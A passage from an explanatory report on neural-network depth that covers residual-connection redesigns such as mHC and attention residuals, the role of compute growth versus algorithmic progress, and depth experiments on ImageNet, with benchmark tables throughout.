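H_pre combines the streams into one input for F, H_post distributes F's output among them, and H_res mixes the streams with one another. The network learns all three and adjusts them to the input. F stays the same size, so the extra arithmetic is small.

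With learned mixing, the identity term becomes a product of H_res matrices, a different one for each layer, so the old repeated multiplication across layers returns. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, measured the effect in a 27-billion-parameter model. The product amplified signals by up to about 3,000 times, and the loss jumped around training step 12,000.

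Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires H_res to be doubly stochastic: no entry is negative, and every row and every column sums to 1. For two streams, an example is

H_res = [0.9, 0.1; 0.1, 0.9]

which turns the values 3 and 1 into 2.8 and 1.2. Because each row sums to 1, every new value is a weighted average of the old ones and cannot exceed the largest of them. Because each column sums to 1, the total stays at 4. Multiplying doubly stochastic matrices gives another doubly stochastic matrix, so both properties hold across any number of layers. With a single stream the only such matrix is the number 1, which is the ordinary residual connection.

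The constraint preserves the average of the streams but not their differences. In the example, each layer shrinks the difference by a fifth, so about 1 per cent of it remains after 20 layers. The streams stay distinct only if layers keep adding different values to them.

To obtain such a matrix, mHC makes every entry positive by taking exponentials, then alternately divides the columns and the rows by their sums. It stops after 20 rounds, so the sums are not exactly 1, but the largest amplification across the model was only about 1.6. Training was as stable as with ordinary residual connections and took 6.7 per cent longer in DeepSeek's optimised version. The final loss was 0.021 lower. Xie and colleagues report these benchmark scores for the three 27-billion-parameter models:

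| Benchmark | Residual connection | Hyper-connections | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 54.3 | 56.3 | 57.6 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 73.7 | 74.3 | 74.7 |
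| PIQA (physical common sense) | 78.5 | 79.9 | 80.5 |

Most of the gain comes from having several streams. The constraint adds at most 2.3 points and slightly lowers the MATH score, so its main benefit is stability.

Even when H_res is controlled, H_post can still amplify what each layer adds. In mHC, the entries of H_post can reach 2. *Motif 3* (Motif Technologies, 2026) describes a 314-billion-parameter model with 53 layers in which this repeated amplification produced extremely large values. Motif Technologies gradually lowered the limit from 2 to 1 during training.

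The streams may also duplicate one another. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) set pairs of streams to zero in a 781-million-parameter mHC model, then restored one stream of each pair. With streams 0 and 2 set to zero, restoring stream 0 undid 81 per cent of the damage and restoring stream 2 undid 75 per cent. With streams 1 and 3 set to zero, restoring stream 1 undid 67 per cent and restoring stream 3 undid 82 per cent. This is one small model, but the results suggest that four streams can hold much less than four times as much information as one.

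### Letting each layer choose its inputs

Attention residuals change what a layer reads. In a pre-norm transformer, every layer receives the sum of all earlier outputs with equal weight. The Kimi Team at Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, replaced the sum with a weighted average in *Attention Residuals* (2026):

h_l = α₀v₀ + α₁v₁ + … + α_{l−1}v_{l−1}

Here v₀ is the token's initial representation and v_i is the output of layer i. The weights are positive and sum to 1. Each is proportional to exp(w_l · Norm(v_i)), where w_l is a vector that layer l learns. Because the weights depend on v_i, they vary from token to token. Since h_l is an average, it does not grow just because layers are added. A late layer can also use an early layer's output directly. Every w_l starts at zero, so each layer initially weights all its inputs equally.

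Storing every layer's output takes a lot of memory in large-scale training, so the practical version groups the layers into about eight blocks, sums the outputs within each block and averages over the blocks. Across models of different sizes, this version reached the same loss as models with ordinary residual connections trained with 1.25 times as much computation. It added less than 4 per cent to training time and less than 2 per cent to the time taken to produce an answer.

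The Kimi Team also trained a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The size of the layer outputs no longer climbed steadily with depth, and the gradients were more even across layers. Scores rose from 36.9 to 44.4 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 53.5 to 57.1 on MATH. Gains on factual benchmarks were smaller, and MMLU-Pro stayed at 52.2. In smaller models with a fixed computing budget, the best ratio of width to number of transformer blocks fell from about 60 to about 45, which means roughly a fifth more layers at equal size.

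It is less clear how much of the improvement depends on choosing layers separately for every token. *Attention Residuals* stresses this ability, but in one of its tests, fixed learned weights gave more than half the improvement of the full method, which uses token-dependent weights. The loss was 1.766 with ordinary residual connections, 1.749 with fixed weights and 1.737 with the full method.

*Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, October 2026) compared these designs at 1.5 billion parameters, using the best learning rate for each. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, was 9.48 for pre-norm, 9.26 for block attention residuals and 9.25 for mHC. Each redesign therefore lowered the loss by about 0.02, close to what DeepSeek and the Kimi Team measured on their own models. A further design, which keeps the ordinary stream and adds a fixed-size memory of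 earlier layers, reached 9.15. In smaller models, that design did worse than pre-norm when the ordinary stream was removed.

Some large models already use the new connections. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* describes the attention residuals in Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and the 80-billion-parameter model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses them too.

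## What did growing computing power contribute?

While researchers were learning to train deep networks, the computing power available to them grew several-fold a year. This growth first made it practical to train networks of more than a few layers. Later, most of the added computing power went into wider layers and more training data, and the number of layers rose comparatively little.

### Why neural networks suit graphics processors

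Engineers designed graphics processors (GPUs) for video games, which repeat the same short calculation for millions of pixels. A network layer also repeats one calculation many times. If the columns of a matrix X hold a batch of inputs, a layer with weight matrix W computes the product WX. The entries of this product don't depend on each other, so a GPU's thousands of small arithmetic units can work on them in parallel.

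Batches also reduce the number of reads from memory. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 units has 16.8 million weights. With one example, the processor fetches each weight for just one multiplication and one addition, so it spends most of its time waiting for weights to arrive. With a batch of 4,096 examples, it can use each weight 4,096 times per fetch.

Width therefore runs in parallel, but layers must run in order, because each needs the results of the one before. Suppose a machine has unlimited arithmetic units. A unit with n inputs can do all its multiplications in one step and then add the products in pairs, which takes log₂ n more steps. Two networks with exactly the same number of weights then take very different times:

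| Layers | Width | Weights | Steps in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4,096 | 134 million | 104 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 134 million | 1,408 |

Both networks do the same amount of arithmetic, but the deeper one would take about 14 times as long on a chip with enough arithmetic units to compute each layer at once. Real chips have too few units to do this for wide layers, so the gap is smaller. Engineers can also put successive layers on different chips and start a new batch as soon as the first chip is free. This keeps all the chips busy, but each input still has to pass through every layer in turn. The number of operations that must happen one after another, called the serial depth, also limits what a network can compute in one pass.

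### The arithmetic of a training run

For a transformer with N parameters and D training tokens, the training compute, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), is about

C ≈ 6ND

In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass takes four operations per parameter because it needs two matrix products, each the same size as the one in the forward pass. One gives the derivatives of the weights, and the other gives the derivatives that pass to the layer below.

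GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP

A processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second would need a century for this computation, while a thousand of them could finish it in 36 days if they shared the work perfectly. The rule leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention, which add only 1 or 2 per cent to the total for GPT-3. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, N is the number of active parameters.

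Most of the computation in training GPT-3 can be done in parallel. OpenAI used batches of up to 3.2 million tokens, and at that size, training on 300 billion tokens takes about 94,000 steps of gradient descent. Each step goes forwards and backwards through 96 layers, so about 18 million layer passes must happen one after another. Each pass contains more than 10¹⁶ operations, most of which the hardware can do at the same time.

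### From gaming cards to clusters

Before 2007, programmers who wanted to train a network on a graphics card had to express the calculation as a series of drawing operations. That year the chip maker NVIDIA released CUDA, which let them write ordinary programs for its cards.

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) used CUDA to test whether plain deep networks really failed or just needed more training time, in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*. They trained fully connected networks by ordinary gradient descent, without convolutions and without first training each layer separately, as was then popular. A single GTX 280 gaming card ran the forward and backward passes 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor. They used MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test digits, and distorted the training images afresh for each pass through the training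 set.

| Hidden layers | Weights (millions) | Training time (hours) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 | 23 | 0.49% |
| 3 | 3.26 | 44 | 0.46% |
| 4 | 6.69 | 67 | 0.41% |
| 5 | 12.11 | 115 | 0.35% |
| 9 | 8.86 | 108 | 0.44% |

The best previously published error, 0.39 per cent, came from a more complicated method. The winning network needed five days, and would have needed about six months at a fortieth of the speed. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms.

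Their results are weaker evidence for depth. As the networks went from two to five hidden layers, they also became wider, so either change could explain the improvement. The network with nine hidden layers had more weights than the one with four, but it made more errors. Computing power had made it possible to train plain networks of moderate depth, but adding layers beyond that brought no visible benefit.

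Two years later, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition in image recognition. It had eight layers and 60 million parameters, and training it required more than the 3 gigabytes of memory on one GTX 580 gaming card. They therefore split each layer across two cards, with half its units on each, and the cards exchanged results only at certain layers. Training took five to six days and made 90 passes through 1.2 million photographs.

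AlexNet performs about 0.7 billion multiplications per image, because a convolutional layer uses each weight at many positions. Training it took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, counting the additions and the backward pass. Training GPT-3 eight years later took more than 600,000 times as much.

The research group Epoch AI estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard (2026) that training compute for frontier language models has kept growing, by 5× a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of 4× to 6×. It lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is a billion times AlexNet's total.

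Better chips explain only part of the growth in training compute. AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. If compute grows 5× a year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much, spending has to grow about 3.4×, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 3.5× for training costs. Over ten years, these rates would multiply performance per dollar by 54 and training compute by nearly ten million. Most of the extra money has gone into using more chips at once. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), larger clusters have been the most significant source of growth since 2018, ahead of longer training runs and faster hardware.

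### Compute grew much faster than depth

The layer counts and widths below are those published by the models' developers. The compute figures for GPT-3 and later models come from the 6ND rule, and those for earlier networks come from counting operations or weight updates. Where a network's layers differ in size, the width given is that of the widest layer.

| Network | Year | Layers | Width | Parameters used per input | Training compute (FLOP) |
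|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best network of Cireşan and colleagues | 2010 | 6 | 2,500 | 12 million | 10¹⁶ |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 8 | 4,096 | 60 million | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| ResNet-152 | 2015 | 152 | 2,048 | 60 million | 10¹⁹ |
| First transformer (large version) | 2017 | 12 | 1,024 | 213 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 96 | 12,288 | 175 billion | 3 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 126 | 16,384 | 405 billion | 4 × 10²⁵ |
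| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 61 | 7,168 | 37 billion | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 94 | 4,096 | 22 billion | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 61 | 7,168 | 32 billion | 3 × 10²⁴ |

From AlexNet to Llama 3.1 405B, compute grew about 80 million-fold and the number of layers about 16-fold. Counting weight matrices in sequence might be fairer, since each transformer layer contains four, but that count still grew only 63-fold, from 8 to 504. ResNet-152, an image network with residual connections, has more layers than any of the language models. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-3 with a third fewer layers, and Motif 3, from 2026, has only 53 layers.

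Part of the reason is that width uses up parameters faster than depth does. In a standard transformer layer of width d, attention has four d × d matrices, and the small network has two matrices of size d × 4d. With L layers, that makes

N ≈ 12Ld²

Doubling the number of layers doubles the parameters, while doubling the width quadruples them. OpenAI's first GPT, from 2018, had 12 layers of width 768. GPT-3 has 8 times as many layers, each 16 times as wide, so its layers hold 2,048 times as many parameters, a factor of 8 from depth and 256 (16²) from width.

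After GPT-3, additional computing power went mainly toward training on more data. Llama 3.1 405B used 120 times as much compute as GPT-3, with 2.3 times as many parameters and 52 times as many training tokens.

### What the scaling laws recommended

Developers had evidence for spending compute this way. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers of many sizes and found that the loss on new text follows simple power laws. With enough data,

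loss ≈ (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where N leaves out the parameters that store the vocabulary. Doubling N lowers the loss by about 5 per cent. The number of layers does not appear in the formula, because the shape of the network made little difference once N was fixed. A model with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3 per cent of the loss of a model with 48 layers of width 1,600.

A three per cent difference in loss is small next to the effect of the size differences that the study covered, but by the same formula, a model needs about one and a half times as many parameters to lower its loss by that much. Shape therefore matters to an engineer with a fixed budget, though it can't replace a thousandfold increase in size. Engineers also have a reason to avoid extreme depth, since a wider model with similar loss is easier to run in parallel.

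Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most new compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, their fit called for about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the tokens. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised this in 2022. They trained more than 400 models and found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. One of their fits was

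loss ≈ 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The constant is the loss that remains at any scale, the second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from having too little data. For GPT-3 the parameter term is 0.06 and the data term is 0.25, so more text would have lowered its loss much more than a larger network.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Both have 80 layers, but Chinchilla is half as wide:

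| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters | Tokens | Loss by the formula | MMLU exam score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 80 | 16,384 | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.99 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 80 | 8,192 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 67.6% |

The constants are less certain than they look in the formula. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the data in 2024 and got different values, but their results still supported increasing parameters and tokens together.

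### Was compute the driver?

The computer scientist Richard Sutton gave the best-known argument for the importance of computing power in a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson". Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision repeatedly built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods based on search and learning overtook those programs as computers became faster. Sutton concluded that methods that keep improving with more computation win in the long run.

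This argument is about which algorithms to choose, so it does not imply that algorithms contribute little. The deep plain networks of 2015 show that compute alone was not always enough. Training them longer did not fix their poor performance, and more compute helped very deep networks only once they had residual connections.

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by the compute it saves, so a method that reaches the same performance with a third of the compute counts as a threefold gain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates a total gain of about 20,000-fold over nine years, or roughly threefold a year. The transformer accounts for a factor of seven, which is nearly two years of progress at that rate. According to the paper, however, growing compute likely contributed most to recent gains in performance.

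A later estimate is higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wanted to compare models across years, which is difficult because models soon reach the top score on most tests. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks by assuming that

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where σ is the sigmoid, C_m the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty and α_b a slope. Fitting all the scores together puts models that never took the same test on one scale. From this scale, Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The method reduces a model's capability to a single number, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

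These gains multiply, so their logarithms give a rough estimate of each one's share. If compute grows 5× a year and better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year, compute accounts for 59 per cent of the combined growth. If algorithms cut it by a factor of 6, compute's share is 47 per cent. On these estimates, neither contributes far more than the other.

The contributions of computing power and algorithms are not separate, because the gain from some algorithms depends on how much compute is available. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network that reads tokens in order. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a fairly easy target loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The additional factor of nearly four appears only when there is enough compute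 to aim for the harder target, so it is due as much to compute as to the algorithm. By contrast, the gain from using the Adam optimiser instead of plain gradient descent seemed to be the same at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that some innovations do harm at small scales, so a researcher with little compute would reject them.

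Finding better algorithms also takes compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45

Under the assumed exponents, doubling the compute for experiments speeds up progress by 37 per cent if the number of researchers stays the same. The mechanism is plausible because researchers must run experiments to find out which ideas work.

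The newest evidence comes from inside Anthropic, a leading company that develops the Claude models. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, led the 2020 scaling study. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's record of pretraining loss, which is measured after a model has learned to predict text and before reinforcement learning rewards it for good answers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that set new performance records. Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability and that outside estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high.

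In a thread started by backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, the outside estimator Vladimir Nesov lowered an earlier guess of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4.x, suggesting a smaller model and half as many chips' worth of compute. Nesov also pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. Many developers no longer publish their training compute, so if outside estimates for other companies are also too high, the growth trend for frontier models may be somewhat overstated.

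A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP is about 2.6 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. Under the 2020 scaling law for compute, loss falls with compute C as C^(−0.05), so this increase would lower it by about 5 per cent. It is hard to explain two years of progress with so small a reduction, and better training methods and data must have contributed much of the rest.

Some of the gains came from training after pretraining. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's combined capability index.

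Kaplan's claim is about the compute used in a single training run, which is much less than a company's total. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it.

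## What did deeper networks achieve in image recognition?

Between 2012 and 2015, the winning networks in the best-known image recognition contest grew from 8 layers to 152, and their error rate fell by more than three-quarters. Much else changed in those years, so the contest results alone don't show how much of the improvement came from depth. Experiments that compare networks of different depths are better evidence. In those experiments, going from a few layers to a few dozen helped a great deal, and going further helped much less.

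### The ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that online workers labelled by hand. The ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, used a subset with 1,000 categories, including keyboards and 120 breeds of dog. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs, and the organisers tested the programs on other photographs whose labels they kept secret.

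The main measure was top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the correct category was not among a program's five guesses. Allowing five guesses makes sense because each photograph has only one official label, even if it shows several objects. Five random guesses would give an error of 99.5 per cent. Top-1 error counts only the first guess, so it is higher.

Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, list the entries up to 2014, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the later winners:

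| Year | Entry | Layers | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Winner, with hand-designed features | – | 28.2% |
| 2012 | Runner-up, with hand-designed features | – | 26.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet, winner | 8 | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai, winner | 8 in the published design | 11.7% |
| 2014 | VGG, runner-up | up to 19 | 7.3% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet, winner | 22 | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet, winner | up to 152 | 3.57% |
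| 2017 | SENet, winner | 154 | 2.25% |

AlexNet's error was almost ten points lower than the runner-up's, and by 2014 all the leading entrants used convolutional networks. VGG, from the University of Oxford, was a plain stack of layers with small filters. GoogLeNet ran filters of several sizes side by side in each block. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) explains that this design allowed a deeper and wider network without using more computation. ResNet added residual connections.

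People make errors on this test too, at a rate of about 5.1 per cent according to an estimate based on 1,500 of the photographs. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), from the Microsoft team that later built ResNet, reported an error rate of 4.94 per cent, the first published result below that figure. The difference of 0.16 points is well within the human estimate's sampling error of about 0.6 points. Many of the human mistakes came from confusing similar categories, such as breeds of dog, or from not knowing that a category was on the list. The Microsoft team warned that its result did not mean machines were generally better than people at recognising objects.

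### What else improved

Some of the progress came without added depth. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, kept AlexNet's eight layers but gave the first one smaller filters, 7 × 7 pixels instead of 11 × 11, and placed them closer together. This lowered the top-5 error of a single network from 18.1 to 16.5 per cent, and widening three of the middle layers lowered it to 16.0. Zeiler's company, Clarifai, won the 2013 contest with an entry based on this work. In 2017, SENet cut ResNet's error by more than a third with almost the same number of layers.

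Entrants also reduced their error by averaging more predictions. ResNet-152 had a top-5 error of 5.71 per cent when He and colleagues averaged its predictions over ten crops of each photograph, and 4.49 per cent when they averaged over several image sizes. Combining six networks brought the error down to the winning 3.57 per cent, although that figure is for the test set and the other two are for a separate validation set. Together these steps lowered the error by 2.1 points, compared with 1.8 points from going from 34 layers to 152.

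Averaging the predictions of several networks can even reverse a ranking. GoogLeNet won in 2014 by averaging seven networks, but a single GoogLeNet had an error of 7.9 per cent. The Oxford team later got 7.0 per cent from a single VGG network, which was slightly shallower.

### Comparing networks of different depths

Zeiler and Fergus removed layers from AlexNet and trained each shortened network from scratch. Layers 3 and 4 are convolutional, and layers 6 and 7 are fully connected.

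| Layers removed | Layers left | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 18.1% |
| 7 | 7 | 18.4% |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 22.1% |
| 6 and 7 | 6 | 22.4% |
| 3, 4, 6 and 7 | 4 | 50.1% |

When Zeiler and Fergus removed either of two pairs of layers from an eight-layer network, its error on new photographs rose by about 4 percentage points, but removing both pairs raised it by 32. The remaining four-layer network also got 71 per cent of its training photographs wrong on the first guess, compared with 35 per cent for the full network, so overfitting did not explain the higher error. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that overall depth mattered more than any particular group of layers.

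The number of weights does not explain these results well. Layers 6 and 7 hold most of AlexNet's weights, and layers 3 and 4 hold less than 3 per cent of them, yet removing either pair increased the error by a similar amount. However, Zeiler and Fergus did not widen the remaining layers to compensate, so the shortened networks were smaller as well as shallower.

Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, started with 11 layers and added more. Their VGG networks all follow the same plan, with a stack of convolutional layers and then three fully connected ones:

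| Layers | Parameters (millions) | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 133 | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| 13 | 133 | 28.7% | 9.9% |
| 16, three of them with 1 × 1 filters | 134 | 28.1% | 9.4% |
| 16, all convolutions 3 × 3 | 138 | 27.0% | 8.8% |
| 19 | 144 | 27.3% | 9.0% |

Going from 16 to 19 layers brought almost no further benefit. With a better training procedure that varied the size of the images, the best 16-layer network had an error rate of 8.1 per cent and the 19-layer network had one of 8.0 per cent.

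A 1 × 1 filter covers a single position, so it adds a nonlinear step without covering any more of the image. Adding three layers of these filters to the 13-layer network lowered the top-5 error by 0.5 points, and enlarging the filters to 3 × 3 lowered it by another 0.6 points. About half the benefit of the three layers therefore came from covering more of the image.

Simonyan and Zisserman also replaced each pair of 3 × 3 layers in the 13-layer network with one 5 × 5 layer, which covers the same area. The resulting eight-layer network had a 7 per cent higher top-1 error. If its layers kept the same output widths, its convolutions had about 10.9 million weights, compared with 9.4 million in the deeper network. The higher error is strong evidence that depth itself helps, because the two networks cover the same areas and are similar in size.

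Replacing a single layer with a stack of 3 × 3 layers saves more weights when the original layer has larger filters. Three 3 × 3 layers with C channels each have 27C² weights, while a single 7 × 7 layer covering the same area has 49C².

Beyond about 20 layers, the result depends on residual connections. He and colleagues trained networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet with and without them, using the same number of parameters at each depth. Without residual connections, going from 18 to 34 layers raised the top-1 error from 27.9 to 28.5 per cent. With them, it fell from 27.9 to 25.0. Deeper residual networks did better still, here starting from a 34-layer version with slightly different shortcuts:

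| Layers | Multiplications per image (billions) | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 3.6 | 24.52% | 7.46% |
| 50 | 3.8 | 22.85% | 6.71% |
| 101 | 7.6 | 21.75% | 6.05% |
| 152 | 11.3 | 21.43% | 5.71% |

The step from 34 to 50 layers took hardly any extra arithmetic, but it also changed the design of the blocks and made their outputs four times as wide. The networks with 50, 101 and 152 layers share one design, so comparing them is a better test of depth. The first 51 extra layers lowered the top-5 error by 0.66 points and the next 51 by 0.34. Together, the 102 extra layers tripled the arithmetic, and the experiment does not show whether using that arithmetic for wider layers would have lowered the error as much.

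### What successive layers detect

Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see what the units in a trained network respond to. They picked one strong response, set all the others in that layer to zero, and ran the network's operations in reverse, back to pixels. This produced an image of the pattern that caused the response.

They also measured how useful each layer's output was for a new task. They froze the trained layers and added a simple linear classifier on top to recognise the 256 categories of another collection, Caltech-256, using 60 training photographs of each.

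| Layer | What its units typically respond to | Accuracy on Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edges and patches of colour | 24.6% |
| 2 | Corners and combinations of edges and colours | 39.6% |
| 3 | Textures, such as mesh, and text | 46.0% |
| 4 | Parts, such as dogs' faces and birds' legs | 51.3% |
| 5 | Whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs | 65.6% |

A classifier on layer 7 reached 71.7 per cent accuracy. Each stage of the network therefore made the categories easier to tell apart, even when they came from a different collection.

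In another test, Zeiler and Fergus covered the same part of the face, such as the left eye, in five photographs of dogs. They measured how much the resulting changes in layer 5 differed between photographs. The difference was 0.067 to 0.079 for eyes and noses and 0.107 for random areas, which suggests that layer 5 represents the same part similarly in different dogs.

These findings fit the argument that recognising objects is a compositional task, but part of the pattern is built into the architecture. A unit in the first layer takes input from only 7 × 7 pixels of an image that is 224 pixels wide, so it could not detect a whole dog whatever its weights. Units in later layers take input from larger areas and can respond to larger things. They become specific to dogs or keyboards because of training, not the architecture.

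Not all units detect sensible parts of objects. One unit in layer 5 responded to the grass in the background. An image of what activates a dog unit also does not show that the network assembled the dog from faces and legs detected one layer earlier, or that a shallower network could not recognise dogs in another way.

### Can a shallow network copy a deep one?

Ba and Caruana (2013), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, trained shallow networks to imitate deep ones. They ran a trained deep network (the teacher) on a large set of images, recorded its score for every category, and trained a shallow network (the student) to reproduce those scores. The scores contain more information than labels because they can show that a picture of a cat looks more like a dog than like a truck.

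For the small CIFAR-10 images, their student had one convolutional layer and one fully connected hidden layer of 30,000 units:

| Network | Error |
|---|---|
| Student network trained on the labels | 21.8% |
| Student copying one deep network | 15.1% |
| Student copying four deep networks | 14.2% |
| One deep network | 12.0% |
| Four deep networks averaged | 11.0% |

The shallow network could represent a much better function than the one it learned from the labels, so limits on what it could represent do not fully explain its poor result. Part of the gain may have come from a million extra images that Ba and Caruana used for copying. But they found a similar effect in speech recognition without extra data. A network with one hidden layer had an error of 23.1 per cent when trained on the labels and 21.6 per cent when it copied deep networks. A network with three hidden layers and about the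 same number of parameters had an error of 21.9 per cent.

In the image experiment, the student had about 30 times as many parameters as its teacher, and the teacher performed well below the best networks of the time. In *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016) set out to correct these weaknesses. They used a better teacher, a group of 16 networks with eight convolutional layers each and a combined error of 6.2 per cent. They limited the students to 31.6 million parameters and searched automatically for the best widths and training settings, so that poor training was less likely to explain a failure.

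They first trained networks of different depths on the labels alone:

| Convolutional layers | Parameters (millions) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15.4% |
| 2 | 10 | 11.1% |
| 3 | 10 | 8.8% |
| 4 | 10 | 8.25% |
| 8 | 5.3 | 7.22% |

Copying the teacher improved the networks with one to four convolutional layers, but students without several convolutional layers still could not match the deep networks. Urban and colleagues concluded that a student needs multiple convolutional layers, though fewer than its teacher. This conclusion applies only to networks of similar size and to the training methods the team tried, because the universal approximation theorem guarantees that a wide enough shallow network could copy the teacher.

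### Wider instead of deeper

Once a network has enough layers, making it wider can work better than making it deeper. In *Wide Residual Networks* (2016), Zagoruyko and Komodakis report that a wide residual network with only 16 layers was more accurate and more efficient than all earlier residual networks, including those with a thousand layers. They consider the residual connection a weakness as well as a strength, because it lets a block pass its input through while learning very little. Measurements by He and colleagues fit this explanation. Among residual networks of 20, 56 and 110 layers, each layer changed the signal less in the deeper networks.

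Layers can also run side by side. *Non-deep Networks* (2021) describes ParNet, which splits its layers among parallel branches and has a depth of only 12. Its top-1 error on ImageNet was 19.3 per cent, about the same as ResNet-152's best single-network result of 19.4 per cent in 2015. Training methods had improved in the meantime, so the difference in depth is not the only difference between the two results, but they do show that this accuracy no longer requires a depth close to 152.

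Fischer and Pitts (2026), in *Effect of Convolutional Depth on Image Recognition Performance*, trained several network designs on CIFAR-10 with the same settings to find out when added depth helps. They report that VGG's accuracy barely rose between 16 and 19 layers, from 71.5 to 71.8 per cent, while ResNet's rose from 69.8 per cent at 18 layers to 76.1 at 50. They conclude that depth helps only if the architecture keeps training stable.

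The earlier experiments support that conclusion better than these numbers do. A 20-layer residual network had already reached 91 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2015, and the results Fischer and Pitts report are much closer to what their networks usually achieve on ImageNet.

### How deep image models are now

After the contest's classification track ended in 2017, transformers replaced convolutional networks in most of the largest image models. Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced the vision transformer in 2020. It cuts an image into small square patches and treats each patch as a token. Their largest model had 32 layers.

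Google's CoCa, from 2022, reached a top-1 error of 9.0 per cent on ImageNet, less than half that of ResNet-152. CoCa's image encoder has 40 layers and about a billion parameters, and CoCa was trained on billions of images, so depth is only one of many differences between the two models. Meta's DINOv3, from 2025, also has 40 layers, with 6.7 billion parameters.

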